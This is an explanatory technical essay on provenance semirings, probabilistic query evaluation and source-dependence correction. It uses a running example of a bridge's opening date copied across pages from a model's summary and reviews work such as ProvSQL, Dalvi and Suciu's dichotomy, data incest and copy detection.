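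Green and colleagues define a claim's label as the sum of the labels of all its derivation trees, and they show that the least solution of the equations gives the same result. The sum can be infinite, so they replace polynomials with power series, which can have infinitely many terms. In one of their examples, a network contains a link from a point to itself, with the label s, and a rule joins any two routes into a longer one. The label v of the route from the point to itself satisfies v = s + v², and the solution is v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …. The coefficient 5 means that there are five ways to assemble a route that uses the link four times. A single coefficient can also be infinite when two claims follow directly from each other, as when two pages are copied from each other and the copying has no token of its own.

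Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) observe in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* that such labels can seem unnatural for a finite database. They compare six definitions of provenance for recursive queries. One of their test cases has the same form as the wiki's circle, with A and B together implying A. A has the label x and B has the label y. Summing over all derivation trees gives x + xy + xy² + …, while a definition that excludes any tree in which a claim helps to derive itself gives just x.

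Another definition keeps only the trees with the fewest levels. Some Datalog engines, such as Soufflé, store provenance this way because short explanations are useful for debugging, but the method can lose evidence. Suppose the date follows from the summary in one step but from the archive scan in two, through a catalogue entry. The engine would record only m, and if the keeper later withdrew the summary, the date would seem to have no support.

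Of the six definitions, only the one without self-derivation has every property on Bourgaux and colleagues' list, including giving the right label after a deletion. But it does not match any of the standard evaluation methods they examined. They also show that no efficient method can build a compact representation of it for every query unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This difficulty does not arise in absorptive semirings, where the definition always agrees with the sum over all trees. The fewest-levels definition can differ from that sum even in an absorptive semiring.

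### Queries about what is absent

Positive queries can combine records but cannot test whether a record is absent. An archivist might want to list the dates that appear in the model's summary but not in the archive, which requires a form of subtraction. The usual choice is monus, written ⊖. The label u ⊖ v is the smallest label that gives at least u when added to v. For counts, 5 ⊖ 3 is 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 is 0. For true-or-false formulas, u ⊖ v means "u and not v".

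Ordinary polynomials are no longer the most general form of label once monus is added. Monus subtracts their coefficients term by term, so if m stands for the summary and a for the scan, m ⊖ a is m, which doesn't record the scan. Both sources give 1931, so the correct count for that date is 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, but substituting 1 for m in the polynomial gives 1.

One remedy is to leave the subtraction in the label unevaluated until the tokens have values. *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (Damásio, Analyti and Antoniou, 2012) applies this remedy to SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs. Its example query lists people's accounts and adds the provider's home page where there is one. David's bank has a home page, so his row depends on two records, one for the account and one for the page. If someone deletes the page record, the query instead returns a row for David with only the account. Deleting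 a record can therefore produce a new answer, which never happens with a positive query.

Sen and colleagues show that multiplication does not distribute over monus for polynomials, contrary to earlier work. The bridge's tokens provide a simple counterexample. Subtracting first gives (m + a)·(m ⊖ a) = (m + a)·m = m² + ma, while multiplying out first gives (m² + ma) ⊖ (ma + a²) = m². The team verified its corrections in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

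Explaining why an answer is missing takes more work than explaining one that is there, because the explanation has to cover every possible derivation and show why it fails. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) uses the example of a small table of train connections between four cities. To explain why nobody can travel from Seattle to New York with exactly one change, the system must consider changing in each of the four cities and show which connection is missing. In a large database, the number of failed derivations can become enormous.

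### Counting records inside a query

Sums and counts cause a different problem, because labels on rows alone would require a separate row for each possible total. Amsterdamer and colleagues consider a department with three salaries, 20, 10 and 15. If any of the three records may be wrong, there are seven possible totals, one for each non-empty combination of records, and n records can give as many as 2ⁿ − 1. The researchers therefore attach tokens to the values as well and write the total as p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15, where ⊗ ties a token to a number. This expression has one term per record and gives a total once the tokens are assigned suitable values, such as numbers of copies.

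Until then, nobody can say whether the total exceeds 30. The same difficulty arises with a sensible-looking rule for a store of claims, which is to accept a date only if at least two records give it. In SQL, the standard database language, such conditions follow the word HAVING. Sen and colleagues evaluate them by going through the possible worlds, which are all the ways of choosing some of the records. Each world has a label that is true when the chosen records hold and the others do not, and the answer's label is the sum of the labels of the worlds that meet the condition. For three independent records, the label for "at least two" becomes (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃).

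Three of the four bridge records share the token m, so the four are not independent. If m holds, all three hold and the date passes. If only a holds, there is just one record and the date fails. The formula for "at least two records give 1931" therefore reduces to m. Although the rule was meant to require corroboration, its result depends entirely on the model's guess, and the archive scan has no effect.

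This method can be slow because, even for a fixed query, deciding whether the label is nonzero can be NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. Sen and colleagues give faster algorithms for some conditions on counts, sums, minimums and maximums, especially in absorptive semirings.

### The size of the record and the cost of keeping it

A polynomial written out in full can be far larger than the data it is built from. Suppose a claim spreads from one root through 20 layers of web pages, with two pages in each layer, and each page cites both pages in the layer before. A reader of both pages in the last layer can trace the claim back to the root by 2²⁰ routes, or slightly over a million, and the polynomial has one term for each route.

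A circuit avoids writing them all out, because it is a network of additions and multiplications in which any intermediate result can feed several later steps. Each page's label is calculated once and used by both pages that cite it, so about 120 operations are enough for the whole example. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in absorptive semirings, every Datalog query has circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the database. A formula can be much larger, because an intermediate result must be written out again each time it is used. For the query that asks which points in a network are connected, formula size must grow faster than any polynomial.

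*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension of the free database PostgreSQL that stores provenance as circuits. Users choose which tables to track, and ProvSQL adds a column of identifiers to each. It rewrites queries so that PostgreSQL also computes an identifier for each result from the operation and its inputs. The same query on the same data therefore always produces the same identifiers. ProvSQL stores the circuit in separate append-only files. If a query contains something ProvSQL cannot track, the user gets an error message instead of incorrect provenance.

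The stored circuit works for any semiring, with or without monus, and users can evaluate it later as a count, as why-provenance or in some other form. But ProvSQL gives every base row its own random identifier. It would start with four separate tokens for the bridge's date, because the wiki editor and the blogger copied the date outside the database. The keeper has to account for this copying by assigning the value m to all three rows when evaluating the circuit.

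Sen and colleagues measured how much recording provenance slows queries, using databases of 1 to 10 GB from TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a company's business records. A set of 18 test queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without, and this ratio hardly changed with database size. For two of the benchmark's own queries the ratio was higher, though still below four. For another, the overhead disappeared at 8 GB because the rewriting happened to make PostgreSQL choose a faster plan. GProM, another provenance system, failed on five of the 18 test queries, three of them because it ran out of memory.

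A threefold slowdown is probably acceptable for a store that people consult for single facts. Limits on what ProvSQL can track may matter more. Only six of the benchmark's 22 queries ran without changes, and one of those, which calculates eight aggregates over the largest table, ran out of memory on databases above 2 GB. The version tested also did not support recursive queries, so whoever maintained the store would have had to solve the equations for circular citations outside the database.

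## How does a database turn uncertain records into the probability of an answer?

The keeper of the bridge store has a probability for each base record: 0.7 for the model's summary (m), 0.6 for the archive scan (a) and 0.9 for the tunnel record (t). Computing the probability of an answer from these is called probabilistic query evaluation. The definition of this probability is simple, but applying it directly to a large store would take far too long, so most of the research is about finding shortcuts.

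### Possible worlds

*Probabilistic Databases with MarkoViews* (Jha and Suciu, 2012) defines a probabilistic database as a set of possible worlds. Each world is an ordinary database that might be the correct one, and the worlds' probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the worlds in which the query returns it.

The usual shorthand for the list of worlds is a tuple-independent database (a "tuple" is a row), in which each record has its own probability p of being present, independently of the others. The probability of a world is the product of p for each record that is present and 1 − p for each record that is absent. In the bridge store, "present" means "sound". The records of the bridge's date have only two tokens, so there are four worlds.

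| Sound tokens | Probability | Sound record of 1931? |
|---|---|---|
| m and a | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Yes |
| m only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| a only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | No |

The date therefore has probability 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.88. Strictly, this is the probability that at least one record of 1931 is sound, which is slightly lower than the probability that the bridge opened in 1931.

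Each additional token doubles the number of worlds. A store with 100 of them has more than 10³⁰ worlds.

### Lineage first, probability second

To avoid listing the worlds, a database usually computes the answer's lineage, the true-or-false formula over tokens, and then the probability that this formula is true. Sen and colleagues prove that the result matches the definition for the queries that ProvSQL supports, except those with aggregates such as sums. Every world makes each token true or false, and the answer appears in exactly those worlds that make its lineage true, so both calculations add up the probabilities of the same worlds.

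Once the keeper has traced the copies to the summary, the lineage of the bridge's date is "m or m or m or a", which simplifies to "m or a". It is false only if both tokens are false, so its probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If each of the four records had its own token, the probability would be 1 − 0.3³ × 0.4 = 0.989, and the chance that every record of the date is unsound would seem to fall from 12% to about 1%.

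Whether the bridge is older than the tunnel also depends on t. The lineage is "(m and t) or (a and t)", which simplifies to "t and (m or a)", and its probability is 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792.

The keeper can put counts or security levels straight into the provenance polynomial, but not probabilities, because probabilities do not form a semiring with the right meaning. Ordinary addition gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for "m or a". The rule p ⊕ q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) is correct for independent events, but it gives 0.91 for "m or m", which should be 0.7. It also breaks the distributive law. It gives 0.792 for "t and (m or a)" but 1 − 0.37 × 0.46 = 0.830 for the equivalent "(m and t) or (a and t)", because it treats the two uses of t as separate records.

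No rule can calculate the probability of "x or y" from the probabilities of x and y alone, because the answer also depends on how much x and y overlap. If each has probability 0.7, "x or y" has probability 0.7 when they are the same event, 0.91 when they are independent, and 1 when they overlap as little as possible. The lineage contains the missing information about overlap.

### Trio

Trio, a database system developed at Stanford, stored uncertain data together with their lineage. Widom's *Trio* proposed a single system for managing data, their accuracy and their lineage. *Trio-One*, by Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues, describes the first prototype as of late 2006. The prototype ran on top of PostgreSQL and kept a second table for each data table, linking every derived row to the rows it was derived from. Trio left the confidence of a joined row blank until a user asked for it, then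 calculated it from the lineage.

Trio could also store mutually exclusive alternatives. In Mutsuzaki and colleagues' example, a witness, Cathy, saw either a Honda (0.6) or a Mazda (0.4), and Frank drives either a Honda (0.7) or a Mazda (0.3). Frank is a suspect if the cars match. The two kinds of match cannot both occur, so we add their probabilities: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The rule for independent events would give 0.49. If the last digit of the blurred archive scan could be a 1 or a 7, the keeper could use the same feature to store 1931 and 1937 as alternatives within one record.

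Some questions can be answered without lineage. Trio found the expected number of rows in a group by adding up their confidences. The expected number of sound records of the bridge's date is 3 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.7, which is correct even though three of the records are either all sound or all unsound. But 2.7 would be a badly misleading measure of support for the date.

### Why some queries are hard

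An ordinary database can answer a fixed query quickly even when its tables are large, but a probabilistic database can compute the probability of an answer quickly for only some queries. A conjunctive query asks whether there are rows that meet several conditions joined by "and". *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures*, by Dalvi and Suciu, proves that for every conjunctive query on a tuple-independent database, computing the probability either takes polynomial time or is #P-complete.

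Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the database's size. #P is a class of counting problems. A typical one is to count the assignments that make a formula true, whereas the corresponding problem in NP is only to decide whether one exists. No known algorithm solves a #P-complete problem quickly in every case. Researchers call the queries that can be answered in polynomial time "safe".

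Take a store with three uncertain tables. R(x) means that source x is trustworthy, S(x,y) that source x gives a date for bridge y, and T(y) that bridge y is still standing. The query R(x), S(x,y) asks whether any trustworthy source gives a date for any bridge. Suppose there are two sources:

| Source | Trustworthy | Dates the north bridge | Dates the south bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
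| Newspaper | 0.5 | no record | 0.6 |

1. For each source, find the chance that at least one of its dates is sound. This is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 for the museum and 0.6 for the newspaper.
2. Multiply by the chance that the source is trustworthy, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
3. Combine the sources: 1 − 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.692.

The last step is valid because the museum's records and the newspaper's records share no tokens. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of records.

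A simple test shows whether a query that uses each table only once is safe. For any two variables, the set of conditions containing one and the set containing the other must either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other. The query R(x), S(x,y) passes because x occurs in both R and S, and y occurs only in S. Dalvi and Suciu call such queries hierarchical.

The query R(x), S(x,y), T(y) is true if at least one trustworthy source x gives a date for a bridge y that is still standing. It fails the test because x occurs in R and S while y occurs in S and T. The museum and the newspaper both date the south bridge, so the results for both sources now depend on the record of whether that bridge is still standing, and step 3 no longer works. Grouping the records by bridge doesn't help either, because the museum dates both bridges, so both groups depend on the record of whether the museum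 is trustworthy.

The difficulty extends to every other method, because computing the query's probability also solves a hard counting problem. Suppose that, in any network of links between sources and bridges, each link in S has probability 1 and each row of R and T has probability ½. Every choice of sources and bridges is then equally likely, and the query holds if the choice includes a linked source and bridge. With n sources and bridges in total, the number of choices that satisfy the query is its probability times 2ⁿ. In the example, 8 of the 16 choices contain a linked pair, so the probability is 0.5. Counting these choices in an arbitrary network is #P-complete, so a fast method for this query would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

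Queries that use a table twice are harder to classify. Dalvi and Suciu show that R(x,y), R(y,z) is #P-hard. If R lists which page cites which, this query tests whether any page cites a page that cites another, which is one of the simplest questions about citation chains. Other queries contain a part that is #P-hard on its own but are still safe as a whole, because the hard terms cancel.

### Ways round the difficulty

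These hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular store may be much easier. One easier case is a read-once lineage, which can be written so that each token occurs only once. For example, "(m and t) or (a and t)" is read-once because it equals "t and (m or a)". The database can then multiply probabilities at each "and" and use the independent-events rule at each "or". *Towards a Dichotomy for Minimally Factorizing the Provenance* (Makhija, 2021) gives a small database in which even the hard query R(x), S(x,y), T(y) has a read-once lineage, with ten tokens, but adding a single record to S makes the lineage no longer read-once.

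When a token has to occur twice, the database can treat its two possible values separately. Suppose each bridge in the museum example has probability 0.5 of still standing. The query has probability 0.608 if the south bridge is standing and 0.2 if it isn't, so its overall probability is the average, 0.404. Each further shared token may double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially.

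Knowledge compilation reduces this work by storing the case distinctions in a reusable form. A decision diagram tests one token at a time, and different branches can share later tests. For the bridge's date, it tests whether m is sound and, only if m is not, whether a is. Deterministic decomposable circuits are more general. In these circuits, the inputs of each "and" share no tokens, and the inputs of each "or" can never be true together, so multiplying probabilities at each "and" and adding them at each "or" always gives the correct result. The bridge's lineage becomes "m, or (not m and a)", which has probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

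Building such a circuit may take exponential time and space, but evaluating it takes time proportional to its size. Monet (2019), in *Solving a Special Case of the Intensional vs Extensional Conjecture*, points out that users can also change the probabilities and recalculate. If the keeper learns that the model's output was a guess and sets m to 0, the same circuit gives 0.6, the probability of the scan alone.

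It is unclear whether circuits can handle every safe query efficiently. Researchers had conjectured that they cannot, and proved it for decision diagrams. Monet studied a family of safe queries that seemed likely to be too hard for more general circuits as well, but showed how to use negation to build small circuits for every query in the family. The general question was still open when Sen and colleagues wrote about ProvSQL in 2025.

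Another way to avoid this difficulty is to restrict the shape of the data. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, one covers the network with overlapping groups of points, themselves arranged in a tree, so that every link lies inside some group and the groups containing any given point are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that size smallest. Amarilli, Bourhis and Senellart (2016), in *Tractable Lineages on Treelike Instances*, build on their earlier proof that if the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the time needed to compute a query's probability grows only linearly with the data, apart from the time spent on arithmetic with long numbers. This holds for a very broad class of queries, including some that are #P-hard on arbitrary data.

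Copying on the web can produce networks of this kind. If each page copies one earlier page, the treewidth is 1. In the earlier example of 20 layers with two pages each, groups of four pages (two neighbouring layers) are enough, so the treewidth is at most 3 despite the million routes. But if 1,000 pages all cite one another, the treewidth is 999. Amarilli and colleagues also show that the method has a limit. For tables with at most two columns, a single query is hard on every family of networks with unlimited treewidth, provided that high-treewidth examples are easy to construct.

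Sampling works for any lineage. The computer draws random worlds and counts how often the formula is true. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for the tunnel question would typically be within about 0.004 of 0.792. For very unlikely answers, the error may be larger than the probability itself. Dalvi and Suciu's system, MystiQ, used sampling only when it could not find a fast exact plan. Sampling took minutes, while exact plans took seconds.

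Upper and lower bounds are even quicker to compute. Makhija describes a method that treats each occurrence of a repeated token as a separate record. In the museum example, treating the two uses of the south bridge's record as independent gives an upper bound of 0.422. Ignoring the newspaper gives a lower bound of 0.32, since an extra source cannot make the answer less likely. The exact value, 0.404, lies between them. The 0.989 for the bridge's date is also a valid upper bound, but a poor one. The method does not guarantee accuracy, and the bounds get worse the more often a token is repeated, so they are least useful for a claim that many pages have copied.

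### How fast it is in practice

ProvSQL tries several of these methods in turn. It first checks whether the lineage circuit is already read-once. If not, it looks for a tree arrangement with a width of at most 10. If that fails, it passes the lineage to an external compiler called d4.

Sen and colleagues timed this on the same TPC-H databases they had used to time provenance. They gave every uncertain record a probability of 0.5, though the value does not affect the running time of the exact methods. At 1 GB, with a limit of 3,000 seconds, 26 of the 29 test queries finished and three ran out of memory. One of the three joins eight tables, and d4 ran out of memory while compiling its lineage. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the database.

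They also compared ProvSQL with MayBMS, an older system that recognises safe queries and uses fast plans for them. On four safe queries, MayBMS was clearly faster for three and ProvSQL for one. On four unsafe queries, they took about the same time. MayBMS had to run in a virtual machine with fewer processor cores, so the comparison may understate its lead on safe queries. ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic reasoning, ran out of memory on the simplest query with 1 GB of data, and with a tenth of that data it had not finished after five hours.

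Exact probabilities are therefore practical for many ordinary queries, even though ProvSQL does not use the distinction between safe and unsafe queries. But the benchmark uses business records rather than citation networks, so it gives little indication of how long it would take to compute probabilities for claims at the end of long citation chains.

### When records are not independent

The probability of 0.88 for the bridge's date is correct only if the model's errors are independent of the scan's. Suppose a second model also gives 1931, with probability 0.7. If its errors are independent of the other two sources' errors, the probability rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.964. But if both models learned the date from the same web page, they will tend to be wrong together.

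The keeper can represent this by adding a token for the common cause. Suppose the web page is right with probability 0.8, and each model reproduces it correctly with probability 0.875. Each model's statement then still has probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The chance that at least one of the two is sound is 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) = 0.7875, and including the scan raises the probability of the date to 0.915. The tokens are independent again, and the formula accounts for the correlation. ProvSQL supports this by letting users assign a formula instead of a single token to a base record. But somebody has to know about the web page and estimate how reliable it is.

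Contradictions are another kind of dependence. If a guidebook gives 1937 for the same bridge, the guidebook and the summary cannot both be sound. A tuple-independent database still treats them as independent and leaves the summary's probability at 0.7. Jha and Suciu handle such dependence by adding weighted rules, which they call MarkoViews. A weight above 1 makes a combination of records more likely than independence would, a weight below 1 makes it less likely, and a weight of 0 forbids it. Their example of a weight of 0 is the rule that a person has only one doctoral adviser. The rule that a bridge has only one opening date could be given the same weight.

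If the guidebook has probability 0.6, the worlds where both records are sound have a total probability of 0.42. Forbidding those worlds leaves 0.58, including 0.28 where only the summary is sound and 0.18 where only the guidebook is. The summary's probability falls to 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48, and the guidebook's to 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31.

Jha and Suciu prove that the database can always translate such rules into extra independent records and a somewhat longer query, so the existing methods still apply. For weights above 1, the extra records have negative probabilities, but these cancel out and the final result is always between 0 and 1. Evaluating the rules can take a lot of computation because they involve many records, so Jha and Suciu compile them in advance. After this step, a query for the students of advisers named Madden took 15 milliseconds on a database of millions of computing publications.

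### Whether a model's confidence can serve as a probability

All these methods take the records' probabilities as given. When a model writes the records, the obvious source of those probabilities is the model's own confidence. That confidence can serve as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the statements the model makes with 0.7 confidence are right.

*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, on two sets of factual questions, WebQSP and CWQ. It used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When the model answered from memory, the error was 27.7 percentage points on WebQSP and 38.8 on CWQ. Asking the model separately how likely its answer was to be right increased the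 error to 36.5 and 48.5 points.

If the summary's 0.7 in the bridge example were too high by the same 28 points, its true probability would be 0.42, and the date's would fall from 0.88 to 0.77. An exact calculation from the lineage would not reveal the mistake.

Lu and colleagues reduced the error by giving the model outside evidence and an estimate of how reliable it was. A smaller model learned to find relevant paths in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and to score them. For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", the relation "sibling of" leads to Spike and Belle, only one of whom is his brother, so that path gets 0.5. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike and raises the score to 0.75. The score stays below 1 because the formula allows for how few cases it rests on. The calibration error fell to between 3 and 5 points on WebQSP but only to about 18 on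 CWQ. The smaller model had learned from questions with known answers, which someone running a new store may not have.

In *OrLog*, Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of turning model confidence into query probability. Their system answers requests such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". For each candidate, a model scores simple statements such as "this is a museum" and "this is in Paris" by the relative weight it gives to the words "True" and "False". ProbLog then combines the scores. The alternative was to ask the model directly whether the candidate met the whole request.

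When Llama 3.3 70B was given only the candidate's name, OrLog's top result was correct for 16.1% of requests, compared with 19.2% for the direct method, in which the model judged the whole request. When the model was also given a Wikipedia description of the candidate, OrLog did better, with 30.8% compared with 26.3%. OrLog's advantage was largest for requests containing "or", which models often misread as "and".

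Hoveyda and colleagues plausibly blame poor calibration for the weak results without descriptions, but they measured rankings, not calibration. A system can rank candidates correctly even if all its probabilities are too high, so the better results with descriptions don't show that the scores were accurate enough to store. ProbLog also treated the scores for one candidate as independent, although they all came from the same model reading the same text. With Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, OrLog did worse than the direct method even with descriptions.

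Neither study tested a frontier model from 2026, so current models may be better calibrated. Until that is shown, it is safer to base a record's probability on checked results than on the model's own estimate. If the keeper checked 100 of the model's earlier statements and found 70 correct, the true rate would probably lie between 0.61 and 0.79, which would put the probability of the bridge's date between 0.84 and 0.92. But that rate is an average, so a date that the model copied from a document and one that it guessed would both get 0.7. The keeper should therefore measure the rate separately for statements made with and without a source.

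## How should several reports that share one origin be counted?

The figure of 0.88 for the bridge's date is the probability that at least one record of it is sound. Someone who looks up the date usually wants the probability that the bridge opened in 1931, given all the records. The two can differ considerably, and both come out too high if the keeper of the store counts several reports from one origin separately.

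### Whether a witness is right and whether a claim is true

Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge was open by the end of 1931. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If both say yes, either both are right (0.7² = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3² = 0.09), so the probability that the answer is yes is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845. The chance that at least one of two such witnesses is right is higher, at 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, because it includes the 42% of cases in which they disagree.

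This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. A witness who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. Each independent "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each independent "no" divides them by 7/3. If a third witness says no, the odds fall from 49 to 9 back to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7. The chance that at least one of the first two is right doesn't depend on the third witness, so it stays at 0.91 unless the keeper adds a rule like Jha and Suciu's against contradictory records.

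Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, criticised an earlier system, TruthFinder, on this point. TruthFinder scored a value by the probability that at least one of its providers was right, and its designers had to add a "dampening factor" because the scores were too high. In Dong and colleagues' formula, every possible value starts with a weight of 1. A source with accuracy A multiplies the weight of the value it gives by nA / (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong values. A value's probability is its share of the total weight.

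With one possible wrong value, the formula gives the two witnesses 0.845, as before. With more wrong values, two sources are less likely to give the same one by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Say the summary has a 0.7 chance of giving the right year, the archive scan has a 0.6 chance, and both give 1931. The probability that 1931 is right is 0.778 if there is one possible wrong year, and 0.972 if there are ten equally likely ones. The higher figure holds only if errors are spread evenly over the ten. If builders had announced an opening in 1931 and then missed it, a guessing model and a careless clerk might both give that year even though it was wrong.

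Counting copies as independent sources distorts the result even more here than in the lineage calculation. With ten rivals, the summary and the scan leave a 2.8% chance that 1931 is wrong. If the keeper counted the wiki page and the blog post as two more independent sources, that chance would fall to about one in 19,000.

### Data incest

Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks have long faced the problem of estimates that return to their source looking like new evidence. They call this data incest. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) also uses the terms "rumor propagation" and "double counting". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example about restaurant reviews. One diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it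 and posts another, partly because of the first. The first diner then takes the second rating as confirmation and posts a third.

If each diner's own meal multiplies the odds that the restaurant is bad by 7/3, the second diner correctly arrives at a probability of 0.845. The first diner then multiplies by 7/3 again and reaches 0.927, although there have been only two meals. The same would happen if a model retrieved the wiki page and counted it as confirmation of its own guess about the bridge. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, a 2024 study of how such agents learn from one another, shows that data incest can arise when the agents update their beliefs at different times.

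An administrator who knows who read whose reviews can remove the duplication exactly. Combining reviews means multiplying odds, or equivalently adding log-odds, so the administrator can subtract whatever was counted twice. Suppose reviewers 3 and 4 have each read the reviews by 1 and 2, and a fifth person reads those by 3 and 4. Adding the log-odds of 3 and 4 counts 1 and 2 twice, so the administrator subtracts the log-odds of 1 and 2 once each. The weights for reviewers 1 to 4 are therefore −1, −1, 1 and 1.

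Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove that this correction is exact only if every report with a nonzero weight is available to the person who needs it. If the fifth person cannot see reviewer 2's report, no choice of weights can fully correct the total. Their method also requires the administrator to know the network. The equivalent for two sensors is to multiply their estimates and divide by the estimate based on their shared data. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes that tracking the shared data usually takes a lot of computation.

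When nobody knows what two estimates share, engineers often use covariance intersection, which Leonardos and Daniilidis (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations*, credit to Julier and Uhlmann. It works with variance, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is. For independent estimates with variances v₁ and v₂, the combined variance v satisfies 1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂. Covariance intersection instead uses

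1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), both estimates have variance 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

The method never overstates how much the estimates support each other, but it can discard real support. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all sources as completely correlated. A similar rule for the two witnesses would average their log-odds instead of adding them. Their combined answer would have probability 0.7, and would stay at 0.7 even if a hundred independent archives agreed. Funk and colleagues show that knowing which parts of the data are independent allows a less cautious combination.

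It is better to avoid the duplication than to correct for it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors exchange what each new measurement adds, where possible, instead of their full updated estimates. It also recommends checking whether actual errors are as small as the combined estimates imply, since a persistent mismatch may indicate an overlooked correlation. The keeper of the bridge store already follows the first recommendation by giving relays no tokens of their own.

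### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

These remedies don't help much if the blogger never credited the wiki. Dong and colleagues developed a way to infer copying from the contents of the sources alone. Two accurate sources will often agree because both are right, but agreement on a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of copying, since there are usually many possible wrong answers.

The table applies their formulas with the settings they used for a test on bookstores. An independent source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

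| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | Divided by 5 |

If the estimated probability of copying starts at 20%, one shared false answer raises it to 99%, while one shared true answer raises it only to 23%.

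Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues therefore use a program that repeats both steps. It estimates how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, reduces the votes of probable copiers, chooses the answers with the most votes and uses them to estimate dependence again. For example, if three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total.

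In their worked example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about everyone, while the fourth and fifth copied from the third and added some errors. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five scientists. At first the program also suspects copying between the first two sources, with probability 0.87, because they share three answers. Once it provisionally accepts those answers as true, the probability falls to 0.18. It still strongly suspects the last three sources because they share false answers. The program now gives the right employer for four scientists, and it corrects the fifth when it gives more weight to accurate sources.

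The bookstore test used 24,364 listings from 877 online shops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the correct list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for dependence between shops raised this to 83%. Weighting shops by accuracy as well raised it to 87%, and recognising similar author lists raised it to 89%. In a simulation with many copiers, weighting by accuracy without checking for dependence did worse than simple voting. A much-copied source gets many votes, so it looks accurate and is given still more weight.

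The method can fail when copies look independent. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues combined 25 honest sources with a group that all gave the same false answer. Even 1,000 sources could not get that answer accepted if they copied everything from a single member of the group. Six could if they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random. Four could if the member they copied from was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers. Pages written with the help of a good model could resemble this last group, because they are mostly accurate and their authors change some of the model's output.

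The keeper could learn little from the date 1931 alone about whether the blogger copied the wiki. The keeper would have to compare many other dates on the two sites and know that some were wrong. Even then, shared errors would indicate dependence but would not show who copied from whom, or whether both had relied on the same chatbot.

### Counting sources across the web

Comparing every pair of sources is manageable for a few hundred bookshops but not for billions of web pages. Google's Knowledge Vault, an automatically built collection of facts with probabilities attached, used a cruder correction. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) report in *Knowledge Vault* that the system extracted 1.6 billion candidate facts, of which 271 million had a probability above 0.9. It counted each web domain only once per fact, so a thousand pages on one site were treated as one source. It also took the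 square root of the number of sources, so an increase from one source to 100 raised that part of the evidence only tenfold.

The bridge's wiki and the blog are on different domains, so Knowledge Vault would have counted both. Its probabilities could still be right on average. It set the weight for a given number of sources by comparing extracted facts with Freebase, a database built largely by people, and about 90% of the facts it gave a probability of 0.9 were true. But an average correction cannot distinguish a date that ten archives confirm from one that ten blogs copied. The team left proper copy detection for later. Knowledge Vault also treated facts as independent, so two conflicting birthplaces for one person did not automatically lower each other's probability.

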